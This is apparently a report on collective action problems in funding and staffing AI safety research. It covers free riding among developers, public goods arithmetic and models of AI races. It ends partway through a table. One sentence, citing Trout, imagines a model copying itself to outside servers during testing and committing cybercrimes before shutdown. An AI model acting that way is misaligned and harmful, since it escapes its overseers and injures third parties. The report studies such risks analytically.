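# Collective action problems in allocating AI safety researchers across organizations and research agendas

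## The choices that decide where safety researchers work

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model) and evaluation (testing what a model can do and tends to do). The field is small, and nobody assigns its researchers to posts, so where they work depends on many separate decisions about jobs, budgets and grants. These decisions can create a collective action problem, in which each party makes its best choice given what the others choose, but all of them end up worse off than if they had chosen together. Economists and philosophers usually illustrate the idea with street lighting, fish stocks or national defence. Some parts of the safety research case fit the standard theory better than others.

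### Who chooses

Safety researchers choose their employer and, often, their topic. *The Direction of Biomedical Science* (Myers, 2016) observes that scientists in that field, especially those at universities and non-profits, largely decide for themselves what to study, so officials who want different research have to change the incentives and hope that scientists respond. A safety researcher gains a salary, colleagues to learn from, a reputation and perhaps the satisfaction of useful work. She has to learn a research agenda, meaning a line of work with its own problem, methods and account of how it would reduce risk, and that agenda may lead nowhere. If it succeeds, most of the benefit goes to people she will never meet.

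Developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, divide staff and compute (processing power) between safety research and capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list what a company gains from careful development: products worth more to customers, a better reputation, fewer lawsuits and less burdensome regulation. But careful development also requires salaries, testing and time that could have gone into building a system sooner. They expect a company to spend on safety until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. For most of their analysis, they assume that companies care only about profit, which they say is implausible but use as a kind of worst case.

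Funders, mostly philanthropic foundations, choose which projects to pay for. They sell nothing, so their gain is the reduction in risk, which everyone shares. They provide the money and spend staff time judging proposals. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), an overview of published material on hiring, cites an estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers in the field, who together give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Well over half of the philanthropic money probably comes from a single foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Whole categories of projects fall outside what that foundation can support and may struggle to find another funder.

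Governments run institutes that study and test advanced models. They gain expertise and some protection for their citizens, but they have to pay for the institutes and take the blame if rules hold an industry back. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, said that markets reward companies for speed and scale, while governments have to manage risk without stifling progress. Zurek notes that some public-sector jobs require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree, which limits whom governments can hire.

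### The terms, on a dark lane

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines a public good, in the standard way, as something that a person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can easily stop others from using. If Bob pays for a streetlight, for example, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light, and her doing so takes nothing from him. The benefit Sally gets without paying is a spillover. If she relies on it and leaves Bob to pay, she is free riding.

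The same entry works through the arithmetic for a radio station, and its numbers also work for the lamp. The lamp costs 150. Each neighbour values it at 100, so together they value it at 200 and ought to have it. If both pay, each spends 75 and comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each cell below lists Bob's result first.

| | Sally pays | Sally does not pay |
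|---|---|---|
| **Bob pays** | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| **Bob does not pay** | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

Bob does better by keeping his money whatever Sally does, and the same is true for Sally. So neither pays, and the lane stays dark. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The joint optimum is the allocation with the highest total benefit to a stated group. Here that is a lit lane, which is worth 50 to the two of them together after costs.

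The words "to a stated group" matter because what is best for developers as a group can differ from what is best for the public. Companies in a price war would all be better off if they stopped, but customers gain from it, as Askell and colleagues point out. A claim that safety research falls short of "the optimum" therefore means little unless the writer specifies which group it is optimal for.

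Marginal value is the value one more unit adds, as distinct from the average value of the units already there. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a second lamp further along would add 160 for the two neighbours together, and a third, between the first two, would add only 60. The first two lamps are worth 180 each on average, more than the 150 each one costs. Anyone who went by that average would buy the third lamp and lose 90. It is easy to make the same mistake about research agendas. An agenda can have an excellent record and still be a poor place for the next researcher, because those already there have taken the best problems.

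A published safety technique is like the lamp. The encyclopedia counts scientific ideas as public goods because one person's use of an idea leaves it intact for everyone else, and it is hard to exclude people without a patent. Secrecy can also exclude people, so a technique that a company keeps to itself is not a public good in this sense, though the public may still benefit if it makes the company's product safer. Researchers' time is different, since a week spent at one organisation is unavailable to every other. Employers therefore compete for researchers even though many people can share the results of their work, which is one reason the standard theory fits only partly. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the label suits AI safety at all.

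### Cooperation problems and coordination problems

Bob and Sally have a cooperation problem because each gains by defecting, which here means leaving the cost to the other. Better information would not help them. According to Askell and colleagues, it makes sense to cooperate when cooperating has a higher expected value than defecting. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If *p* is the probability that Sally pays, then paying is worth 25*p* − 50(1 − *p*), or 75*p* − 50, to Bob, and not paying is worth 100*p*. Not paying is worth more for every value of *p*, even when Bob is certain that Sally will pay.

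The electrician could instead agree to put up the lamp only if both neighbours sign the contract, and keep a deposit of 50 from anyone who signs alone. Free riding would then be impossible, because neither neighbour would get a lamp without Bob's signature. Signing would still be worth 75*p* − 50 to Bob, but not signing would now be worth zero, so he should sign if he thinks the chance that Sally will sign is above two thirds. Both neighbours want the same outcome, and once both have signed, neither has a reason to back out. They can still fail, because "nobody signs" is also an equilibrium. Game theorists call this type of coordination problem a Stag Hunt, and the neighbours could probably solve it by talking to each other.

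*The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes collective action problems, which involve conflicting interests, from coordination problems, where the obstacle is missing information. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) includes both under collective action. This report uses the broader definition, and calls the first kind cooperation problems, because allocating researchers involves both kinds.

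A developer faces a cooperation problem if it could gain ground on its rivals by moving staff out of safety research. A meeting where everyone agrees that safety matters does not change its incentives. When two foundations each pay for a team to build the same test because neither knew of the other's grant, they have a coordination problem, and a shared list of grants might be enough to solve it. Many cases involve both problems, as when two funders want to avoid duplication but each hopes the other will take the dull project.

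Cooperation is also harder in larger groups. David Hume, whom the encyclopedia quotes, thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow they share, since each sees that the project will fail without him. He thought a thousand could not, because the plan is hard to arrange and each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. A few large developers are closer to the two neighbours, at least in number, while researchers choosing topics are closer to the thousand.

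### Three ways the allocation can go wrong

The field can produce too little safety research in total, or enough research but with too many people on one agenda and hardly anyone on another. Even when the total and the balance between agendas are right, researchers can work for the wrong employers. For example, too few may work at universities or government institutes to check what companies report about their own models.

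Speakers on a panel that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, published as *Current Issues in AI Safety* (2024) disagreed on the first two. The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield said that there was too little work overall and that far too much of the attention went to single AI systems rather than to how many systems and institutions interact. She wanted the neglected lines to grow without anything else shrinking. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, thought that the safety community usually allocated talent reasonably, since nobody knows what will work and it makes sense to try many things. He made two exceptions: newcomers crowd into whatever is fashionable for a couple of years, and the field leans heavily towards technical machine learning at the expense of journalism, government and other disciplines. Neither speaker offered a count, and both were answering a question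 from the chair, Adam Gleave, about which areas should have fewer people "at the margin". Gleave had added that an overrated area could still be a good place to work.

A crowded research area can still benefit from more researchers. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind named evaluations as a popular area that people enter by default, but she thought more work there was probably still useful because many groups can build different tests in parallel and the field can then pick the best.

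The three failures need separate diagnoses, because fixing one can worsen another. For example, a programme that brings in a hundred beginners increases the total number of safety researchers, but it worsens their distribution across agendas if all of them join the most fashionable one.

### When a shortage is only a shortage

Employers in the field constantly complain that they cannot find people, but a shortage alone does not show a collective action problem. If only a few hundred people in the world could do a certain job, even a benevolent planner who controlled all of them would run short. The problem is one of collective action if a joint decision about how to use the same people and money could leave every party better off. Otherwise, the field has a scarcity, possibly a serious one, and the remedy is to train or recruit more people. Similarly, a foundation that turns down good projects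 because its budget has run out is short of money, which does not by itself show a collective action problem among foundations.

AI safety organisations are short of people to supervise new researchers, rather than short of applicants. According to Zurek, many research fellowships in AI safety accept fewer than 3% of applicants (by Zurek's own count, then unpublished), and 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish such programmes in 2026. MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 and heard that a lack of senior researchers held back technical organisations even where funding was available. Each senior person can mentor only so many juniors before quality drops, so organisations hire only people who need little supervision. MATS presents these findings as impressions from interviews, and it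 has an interest in the subject. But its account is specific, and Zurek's overview supports it, though partly because the overview relies on MATS.

This scarcity may well involve a collective action problem. Suppose a senior researcher gives up a day a week for a year to train a beginner, who then takes a job somewhere else. The new employer benefits from training that the first one provided, which is a spillover. Each employer therefore does better to wait for others to train people and then hire them. If they all wait, the field has fewer senior researchers five years later than any of them would like. Neither MATS nor Zurek puts it in these terms, and how often trained juniors leave is an empirical question. But "we cannot find anyone" only becomes a claim about collective action once one adds an incentive like this.

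### Why researchers are harder to move than money

A foundation can move money between research agendas more easily than it can move researchers, who have preferences about what they do, where they live and whom they work for. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, offered money for particular topics. Getting a scientist to move even to a slightly different topic took a substantial amount of funding. The extra cost may still have been worth it, because the scientists who pursued the targeted grants seemed to be more productive. The size of the effect may not carry over to AI safety, since biologists with laboratories to refit may find it harder to switch than people who work on rented computers. Hardly any funder pays for the switch itself, and Myers (2019), in *Scientist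 led or mission oriented*, knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratory.

Different jobs also require different skills. MATS found that at the leading AI companies, safety research and building safety measures into products are distinct jobs. The second takes senior software engineering experience, and companies fill it largely from their own staff. Policy work requires knowledge of how a government operates, which people mostly pick up by working in one. In an earlier round of 31 interviews, published by MATS in 2024 as *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, groups with fewer than ten staff wanted people who could run experiments, while groups of ten to thirty also prioritized managers and communicators. Seniority in other fields does not transfer smoothly. Thirteen professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*,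 with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and consulting, said that entering AI safety was the most complicated career change they had made.

A researcher's move also imposes a loss on her old employer. Suppose she adds 10 units of value where she is and would add 12 at a rival organisation. If she moves, the rival gains 12, her old employer loses 10, and safety research as a whole gains 2. If two juniors she supervised then make slower progress, the total may fall. An experienced mentor may take years to replace. Money spent in one place is also unavailable elsewhere, but one dollar replaces another exactly and nobody's training depends on it.

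Grantmaking also draws on the scarce supply of people who can do safety work. One grantmaker told Zurek that when an effective senior person leaves safety work for grantmaking, the loss to the field is usually huge and may outweigh the benefit, which is partly why foundations often hire young people and let them learn. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled over the same period. According to Zurek, promising projects still go unfunded because nobody has time to assess them.

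## Why each developer pays for less safety research than all would want

A large developer can hire safety researchers out of its own revenue, without applying for grants, and how many it hires depends on what they are worth to it. Economists typically expect it to hire too few, because its rivals can free ride on the research. This can happen even if companies are careful and are not racing each other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that companies may sincerely intend to put safety first and still face shareholders who want them to cut corners. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competition between AI companies, treats the hazard they share separately from the contest to arrive first, and in the standard theory a shared hazard is enough to cause a shortfall.

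### Five developers and a shared pool of researchers

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good a society should have. With an ordinary good such as bread, each buyer stops when another loaf is worth less to him than its price, which is efficient because nobody else can eat the same loaf. But everyone uses the same unit of a public good, so society should add units until the benefits of one more, summed over all users, equal its cost. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, as long as the taxes that pay for the good do not distort other choices.

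Suppose five identical developers all benefit from the total number of safety researchers, *S*, regardless of who employs them. Each developer gains 100 ln(*S*), and each researcher costs 1. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, since doubling the total adds about 69 to each developer's gain whether it rises from 50 to 100 or from 500 to 1,000. One more researcher is worth 100/*S* to each developer.

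A developer deciding alone keeps hiring while another researcher brings it more than she costs, and stops when

100/*S* = 1, so *S* = 100.

If the five decide together, they count the gain to all of them, which is 5 × 100/*S*, and stop when

500/*S* = 1, so *S* = 500.

The second equation is Samuelson's condition. If the developers paid for 500 researchers instead of 100 and split the cost equally, each developer's benefit after costs would rise from 441 to about 521.

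All five prefer that outcome, but none has a reason to maintain its share. When the total is 500, a developer's last researcher is worth only 0.2 to it and still costs 1. If it dismissed all 100 of its safety researchers while the others kept their 400, its gain would fall by about 22 and it would save 100. The other four have the same incentive. Cutting further stops benefiting anyone only when the total has fallen to 100, so 100 is the equilibrium. Bob and Sally's lane stayed completely dark, whereas the developers still fund a fifth of the safety research they would all like.

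Asking the developers how much they value safety research would not solve the problem. Samuelson saw that if people's payments depend on the benefit they report, each has a selfish reason to underreport it. A developer that had to pay into a joint research fund in proportion to the benefit it reported would do the same.

The five-to-one ratio comes partly from assuming logarithmic returns. If returns fell faster, so that one more researcher was worth (100/*S*)² to each developer, developers acting alone would still stop at 100, but the joint optimum would be only about 224. The example also ignores the scarcity of researchers by assuming that each one costs 1 however many the developers hire. If only 300 qualified people existed, the developers would jointly want all 300 but separately employ 100. The theory therefore predicts a shortfall, but its size depends on assumptions about returns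 and costs.

### Group size

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that larger groups fall further short of what they would jointly want. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian derives a version of this result in which the total effort of identical members stays the same as the group grows, while the total that would be best for the group rises. With ten developers instead of five, separate decisions still lead to a total of 100 researchers, but the joint optimum is 1,000.

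That assumes each newcomer gains as much as the first five did. If the ten developers instead divide the same market, so that each gains only 50 ln(*S*), the joint optimum stays at 500 researchers and separate decisions produce 50. Either way, the ten employ a tenth of the researchers they would jointly want, whereas five developers employed a fifth.

In practice, some developers gain more from safety research than others. If one gains 200 ln(*S*) and the other four still gain 100 ln(*S*), the first hires 200 researchers and the others hire none, because 200 is more than they would have paid for. In Varian's model, too, whoever has the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. He points out that this extreme free riding follows from the simple form of the payoffs. In a more realistic version, the developer that benefits most would hire most of the researchers, and the others would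 hire a few.

Olson called a group "privileged" if one of its members gains enough to provide the good whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that states may form such a group on AI safety, since a great power that sets standards for its own benefit may also protect everyone else, but that great powers acting separately could also intensify the competition between them. A privileged group can still provide too little of the good. With one large developer and four smaller ones, the joint optimum is 600 researchers, three times as many as the large one pays for.

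### Harm to people outside the group

A total of 500 researchers is best for the five developers, but other people also lose when an AI system causes harm. Suppose everyone else together gains 1,500 ln(*S*) from safety research. The total benefit of one more researcher is then 2,000/*S*, and the best number for society as a whole is 2,000. Even if the developers cooperated perfectly, they would stop at 500, a quarter of that number.

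Customers can give a developer a reason to prevent some of this harm by refusing to buy a dangerous product, but bystanders cannot. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt third parties, such as a model copying itself to outside servers during testing and committing major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Because no customer is involved, the company has a financial reason to prevent such an accident only if a court would make it pay the victims. Even then, it can lose no more than it owns, and the worst disasters could cost far more.

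Governments could force developers to take account of such harm. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

### How public safety research is

In the example, a researcher at one developer is worth exactly as much to the other four as to their own employer. That is roughly true of published general methods. For instance, a 2017 paper described reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer, and companies have been refining it ever since. Trout notes that economists consistently find more spillovers from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other kinds. According to Blomquist and colleagues, intellectual property rights may delay the spread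 of a safety technique, but the technique tends to influence the whole field eventually, partly because AI researchers have usually published early and shared their code.

Much of the safety work inside a company concerns its own models. Its staff test a new model for dangerous abilities or adjust the filters around it, and most of what they learn is of little use to a rival with a different model. Rivals therefore gain little by free riding, and the company has a good reason to pay for the work as long as it benefits from doing more. But the public benefits more than the company does, because the work also makes outsiders safer without their paying for it.

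Rivals may still gain from this work if the industry shares a reputation. Trout compares AI with American nuclear power, where plant owners realised after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 that they were "hostages of each other", since one careless operator could turn the public against all of them. If AI developers are in the same position, careful testing at one protects the others' business too. Trout was arguing by analogy, though, and had no AI accident on that scale as evidence.

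Other safety work helps to sell the product. Customers want a model that follows instructions and does not make things up, so a company would do some of this work even if it cared nothing about safety. Blomquist and colleagues list several kinds of research that are hard to separate from capability research, including reliability improvements, much technical alignment work and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable). They think monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate. If safety research also makes a model more capable, the company has more reason to do it but also more reason to keep it secret. Companies may also describe capability research as safety research, which is known as "safety-washing".

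So the public goods argument applies fully to published general methods and only partly to the rest. Blomquist and colleagues also find a partial fit, since companies can share safety knowledge but not the staff and computing power that produce it. They worry that calling safety a public good could do some damage. If everyone expects companies to give their safety results away, companies may invest less in producing them, and if safety is seen as the whole world's responsibility, the leading developers may feel less responsible for it. Their paper draws on comparisons with climate, health and nuclear safety and does not try to measure the shortfall in safety research.

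### Why exploratory work should suffer most

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, thinks the shortage is probably worst in exploratory research. He contrasts it with incremental work such as refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a company improves an established technique and can use the result in its next model. Many experts doubt that refinements will be enough for much more capable systems. Some want to design systems that are safe from the start, or to prove mathematically that a system will stay within certain limits. Such projects need scientific breakthroughs, and one developer may pay for a breakthrough that another profits from.

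One reason to expect too little safety research is that a company pays for it up front, and the cost is the same however much the company later sells. Suppose a research programme costs 60 and would save 1 in accident costs on every unit sold. A single company selling 100 units would save 100, so it would fund the programme. If five companies each sold 20 units, each would save only 20, so none would fund it alone. The five would save 100 between them, so the programme would still be worth running once and sharing.

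Spillovers make such sharing likely but take away the reason to go first. The company that runs the programme pays 60 and saves 20, while its four rivals together save 80 and pay nothing. It may also lose customers, since the research cuts its rivals' costs as much as its own. A company choosing between such a programme and refining an existing method for its own model will lean towards refinement, which costs less at the start and benefits rivals less.

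The reasoning is sound, but there is little direct evidence for it. Trout reports that one study found more investment in pollution control in industries dominated by a few companies, as one would expect if competition discouraged such investment. He adds that later work contradicted this finding. He says the mix of incremental and exploratory research that AI will eventually need is unclear, though he strongly suspects there is too little exploratory research. He also has a professional interest in compulsory insurance, one of the remedies he proposes.

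### Adding efforts up

The example adds the researchers up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that contributions to a public good can combine in other ways, and that sometimes only the smallest or only the largest matters. Varian illustrates this with a city's defences. A wall's strength may depend on the builders' total effort, but if its height varies, the enemy comes over at the lowest point. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

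This changes the best allocation for the same five developers. Each gains 100 ln(*M*), where *M* is the size of the largest safety team under the best-effort rule and of the smallest under the weakest-link rule.

| How efforts combine | What separate decisions produce | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 100 researchers, divided in any way | 500 researchers, divided in any way |
| Best single effort | 100 at one developer, none at the others | 500 at one developer, none at the others |
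| Weakest link | The same number at each, anything up to 100 | 100 at each developer |

The joint optimum is 500 researchers in every row. If only the best effort counts, all 500 should be in one place, and a sixth team of 50 would be wasted. A few separate teams may still make sense as separate attempts when nobody knows which approach will work. If the weakest link counts, adding one person to the smallest team does more good than adding any number to the largest.

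Under the weakest-link rule, each developer wants to match the others but has no reason to exceed them. Raising the smallest team by one takes one hire at each of the five developers, so the joint optimum is where 500/*M* = 5, or 100 people each. Each developer would choose to hire 100 if it trusted the others to do the same, so the five have a coordination problem, like the neighbours with the electrician's contract.

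That changes if one developer cares much less, gaining only 20 ln(*M*), and so stops at 20 researchers. The other four then cut back to 20 as well, because any more would be wasted. Raising every team from 20 to 21 would be worth almost 5 to each of the four, at a total cost of 5. They would therefore gain by paying for researchers at the developer that cares least, though a safety-minded funder would not naturally look there first.

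People seem to free ride less than the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-effort rule. Their experiments, in which players moved one after another, strongly confirmed both expectations. This ranking is useful, but players in an experiment do not have shareholders or billions of dollars at stake.

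Different parts of safety research probably follow different rules. Blomquist and colleagues give the joint development of testing standards as an example of total effort. They think fundamental advances, such as ways to prove that software behaves as intended, may depend on the best single effort, because everyone can use a solution once someone finds it. They treat basic safety capacity and monitoring as a weakest-link problem, since an unsafe system built in one country can endanger all the others. The rule can also change for a single technique, because one excellent team may be enough to invent it, but every developer needs people who can apply it.

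AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, was fairly hopeful about the technical problem of making a superintelligent system safe. Its essay compared the problem to deflecting an asteroid, which one capable country has enough reason to do alone, so somebody probably will. AI Impacts was more worried that whoever controlled the system would keep its benefits, because preventing that requires every government to show restraint. The essay took these categories from Scott Barrett, an economist who studies global public goods. Besides total effort, best effort and weakest link, his classification includes goods that require everyone to hold back from something, such as using nuclear weapons, and goods that require everyone to adopt the same standard.

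This optimism seems to conflict with the table, where a single developer provides only a fifth of the best amount. The results differ because stopping an asteroid is an all-or-nothing problem. Suppose a safety breakthrough takes 80 researchers and is worth the cost of 100 researchers to each of the five developers. Any of them would fund it alone, and the only question is which. If it takes 300 researchers, none would fund it alone, though together they would gain the cost of 200 researchers. The asteroid comparison therefore works only if solving the problem costs less than one party would gain from it. AI Impacts also assumed that governments would lead AI development and would not be racing each other. A government has more reason than a company to count harm to its citizens, so the conclusion is weaker for an industry led by companies.

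### Safety work that pays for itself

The main objection is that companies already earn money from safety. Suppose each safety researcher also wins her employer 0.8 in profit from its rivals, because customers prefer the safer product. Her net cost is then 0.2, and the developers keep hiring until 100/*S* = 0.2, which gives 500 researchers. This is also the number they would jointly choose, because customers who only switch developers don't add to the developers' combined profit. If she wins 0.9, they hire 1,000 researchers, twice as many as they would jointly choose. According to Trout, economists have found the same pattern in formal models, where companies with similar enough products may take more care than is efficient in order to win each other's customers.

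*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies this idea to AI by modelling one company that provides a language model and several competing businesses that use it. In its example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over the price of access. The agencies add their own safety training and compete for customers. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

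However, the provider may spend too little on safety. Its work helps every agency, but it receives only part of the benefit through the access fees it negotiates. The provider corresponds to what this report calls a developer, so competition among the businesses that use a model does not remove the problem at the company that trains it.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Customers notice everyday errors and can switch to a competitor. They are much less able to judge whether a model might help someone attack a power grid, and most victims of such an attack would not be customers. A developer that responds to customer demand may therefore employ many people to make its products reliable and very few to study catastrophic risks.

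## How competition for the lead draws effort away from safety

Free riding alone left the five developers in the example above with too few safety researchers. Racing gives each of them a second reason to hire fewer. A developer that employs a safety researcher pays her salary and also loses part of its lead, because she is not improving the next model.

Suppose the lost lead is worth 1 to a developer for each safety researcher it employs. She now costs it 2 in all, and a developer deciding alone stops hiring when

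100/*S* = 2, so *S* = 50.

The total falls from 100 to 50. The joint optimum is still 500, because whatever one developer loses by slipping back, its rivals gain. If all five moved the same number of people into safety at once, their order in the race would not change. (Everyone's products would arrive later, a real cost that the example leaves out.)

The loss of 1 in lead per safety researcher is an assumption. If the race were so tight that each safety researcher meant a loss of 9, the developers would employ only 10 of them. Models of AI races are meant to explain what causes this loss and what makes it larger or smaller.

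### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes the race that later models usually refer back to. In its model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

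Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all *n* teams have chosen the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se*, since it only matters who won if the AI works. The team therefore gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams have no reason to change their safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

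*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Only the product of enmity and the number of teams matters here, so halving the enmity does as much good as halving the number of teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability or everyone's. With *μ* set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
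|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, the danger is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut precautions, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. The danger falls as *μ* rises, because skimping on safety then makes less difference to who wins. If *μ* is high and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can even reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team rarely beats many others.

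These results depend on the assumptions that only one team can win and that safety only slows teams down. Under these assumptions, the team that comes second has no customers, and no team can attract customers by being careful.

### Dividing a fixed budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) centres its model on developers' limited staff and chips. Firms compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. Of the race models, this one is closest to a manager's decision about whether the next hire should work on safety.

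In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

Competition can keep firms racing even when they expect to lose by it. In an invented example, ten firms are racing to build AGI. There is a 60% chance that AGI goes wrong and every firm loses 20. Otherwise, the winner gains 10 and the others gain nothing. The winner's expected payoff is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8, so even the winner would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that withdraws while the other nine continue expects to lose 12, whereas one that stays has a one-in-ten chance of winning and expects to lose 11.6. In the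 University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that firms may as well try to win if they expect to suffer the catastrophe anyway.

The example assumes that one firm's withdrawal would not reduce the danger. If withdrawing cut the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points, the firm would do better to leave. Whether a developer races can therefore depend on how much it believes its own restraint would reduce the danger.

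In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to the University of Chicago article, extra resources can make development safer when there are few competitors, because each can then pursue both safety and speed, but would make the outcome more dangerous in a crowded market.

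### When two developers hold back

In those models, developers make their choices once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who watch each other and can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Each earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can currently handle, rises at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced developer passes it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

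Suppose that at full speed a developer's own progress makes its profit grow at a rate of 2, while its rival's progress shrinks that profit at a rate of 1. The threshold rises at half of full speed. If both developers race, their profits grow at a rate of 1. If both keep level with the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at 0.5 and they run no risk. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to growth, and the developers prefer it only if the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives above the threshold, is below 0.5. (The hazard is taken here to be the same however far above the threshold they go.)

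If a developer that is slightly ahead paces while its rival keeps racing, its own contribution to growth falls from 2 to 1, and the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1.

This leaves a range between 0.5 and 1 in which racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both developers would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone, so they have the same kind of coordination problem as the two neighbours with the electrician's contract. In one worked example from this range, a leader whose rival is determined to race earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit if it slows down, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to keep the leader racing.

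Below the range, pacing cannot last, because either developer would gain by breaking away. Above it, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Even then, a leader already far past the threshold may keep going, because waiting for safety research to catch up may no longer be worthwhile.

*Racing to the Precipice* suggested that information makes races more dangerous, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it helps, because developers can react to what they learn. In the earlier model they chose only once, so learning that a rival was close could only make them less careful. A developer that can hide its progress until it releases an AI model can build up a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing survives only if that delay is short enough.

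*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about whether danger deters developers. In its model, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when developers deploy. The catastrophe would be just as bad for a developer that deployed second, so it gives no developer a reason to let a rival go first. Fudenberg and Koh get a different result because, in their model, a leader that slows down makes the disaster less likely.

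In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises at a fixed rate, so developers don't choose how much safety research to do. Adding safety researchers, at a developer or anywhere else, could still help indirectly by making the threshold rise faster. If it rose at 0.9 of full speed instead of half, the two cutoffs in the example would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Developers would give up less by keeping to a safe pace, so smaller dangers would be enough to make them do it.

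### Separating the contest from the shared hazard

A racing developer has two reasons to neglect safety. It bears only part of the harm it may cause, and it wants to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, tries to separate these reasons using a model in which three developers each choose what share of their compute goes to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all three. If none happens, one developer wins a prize worth half the industry's total value, and those that arrive earlier are more likely to win it.

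The scenario covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule here means a single research share that binds every developer and is set to maximise their joint payoff.

| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
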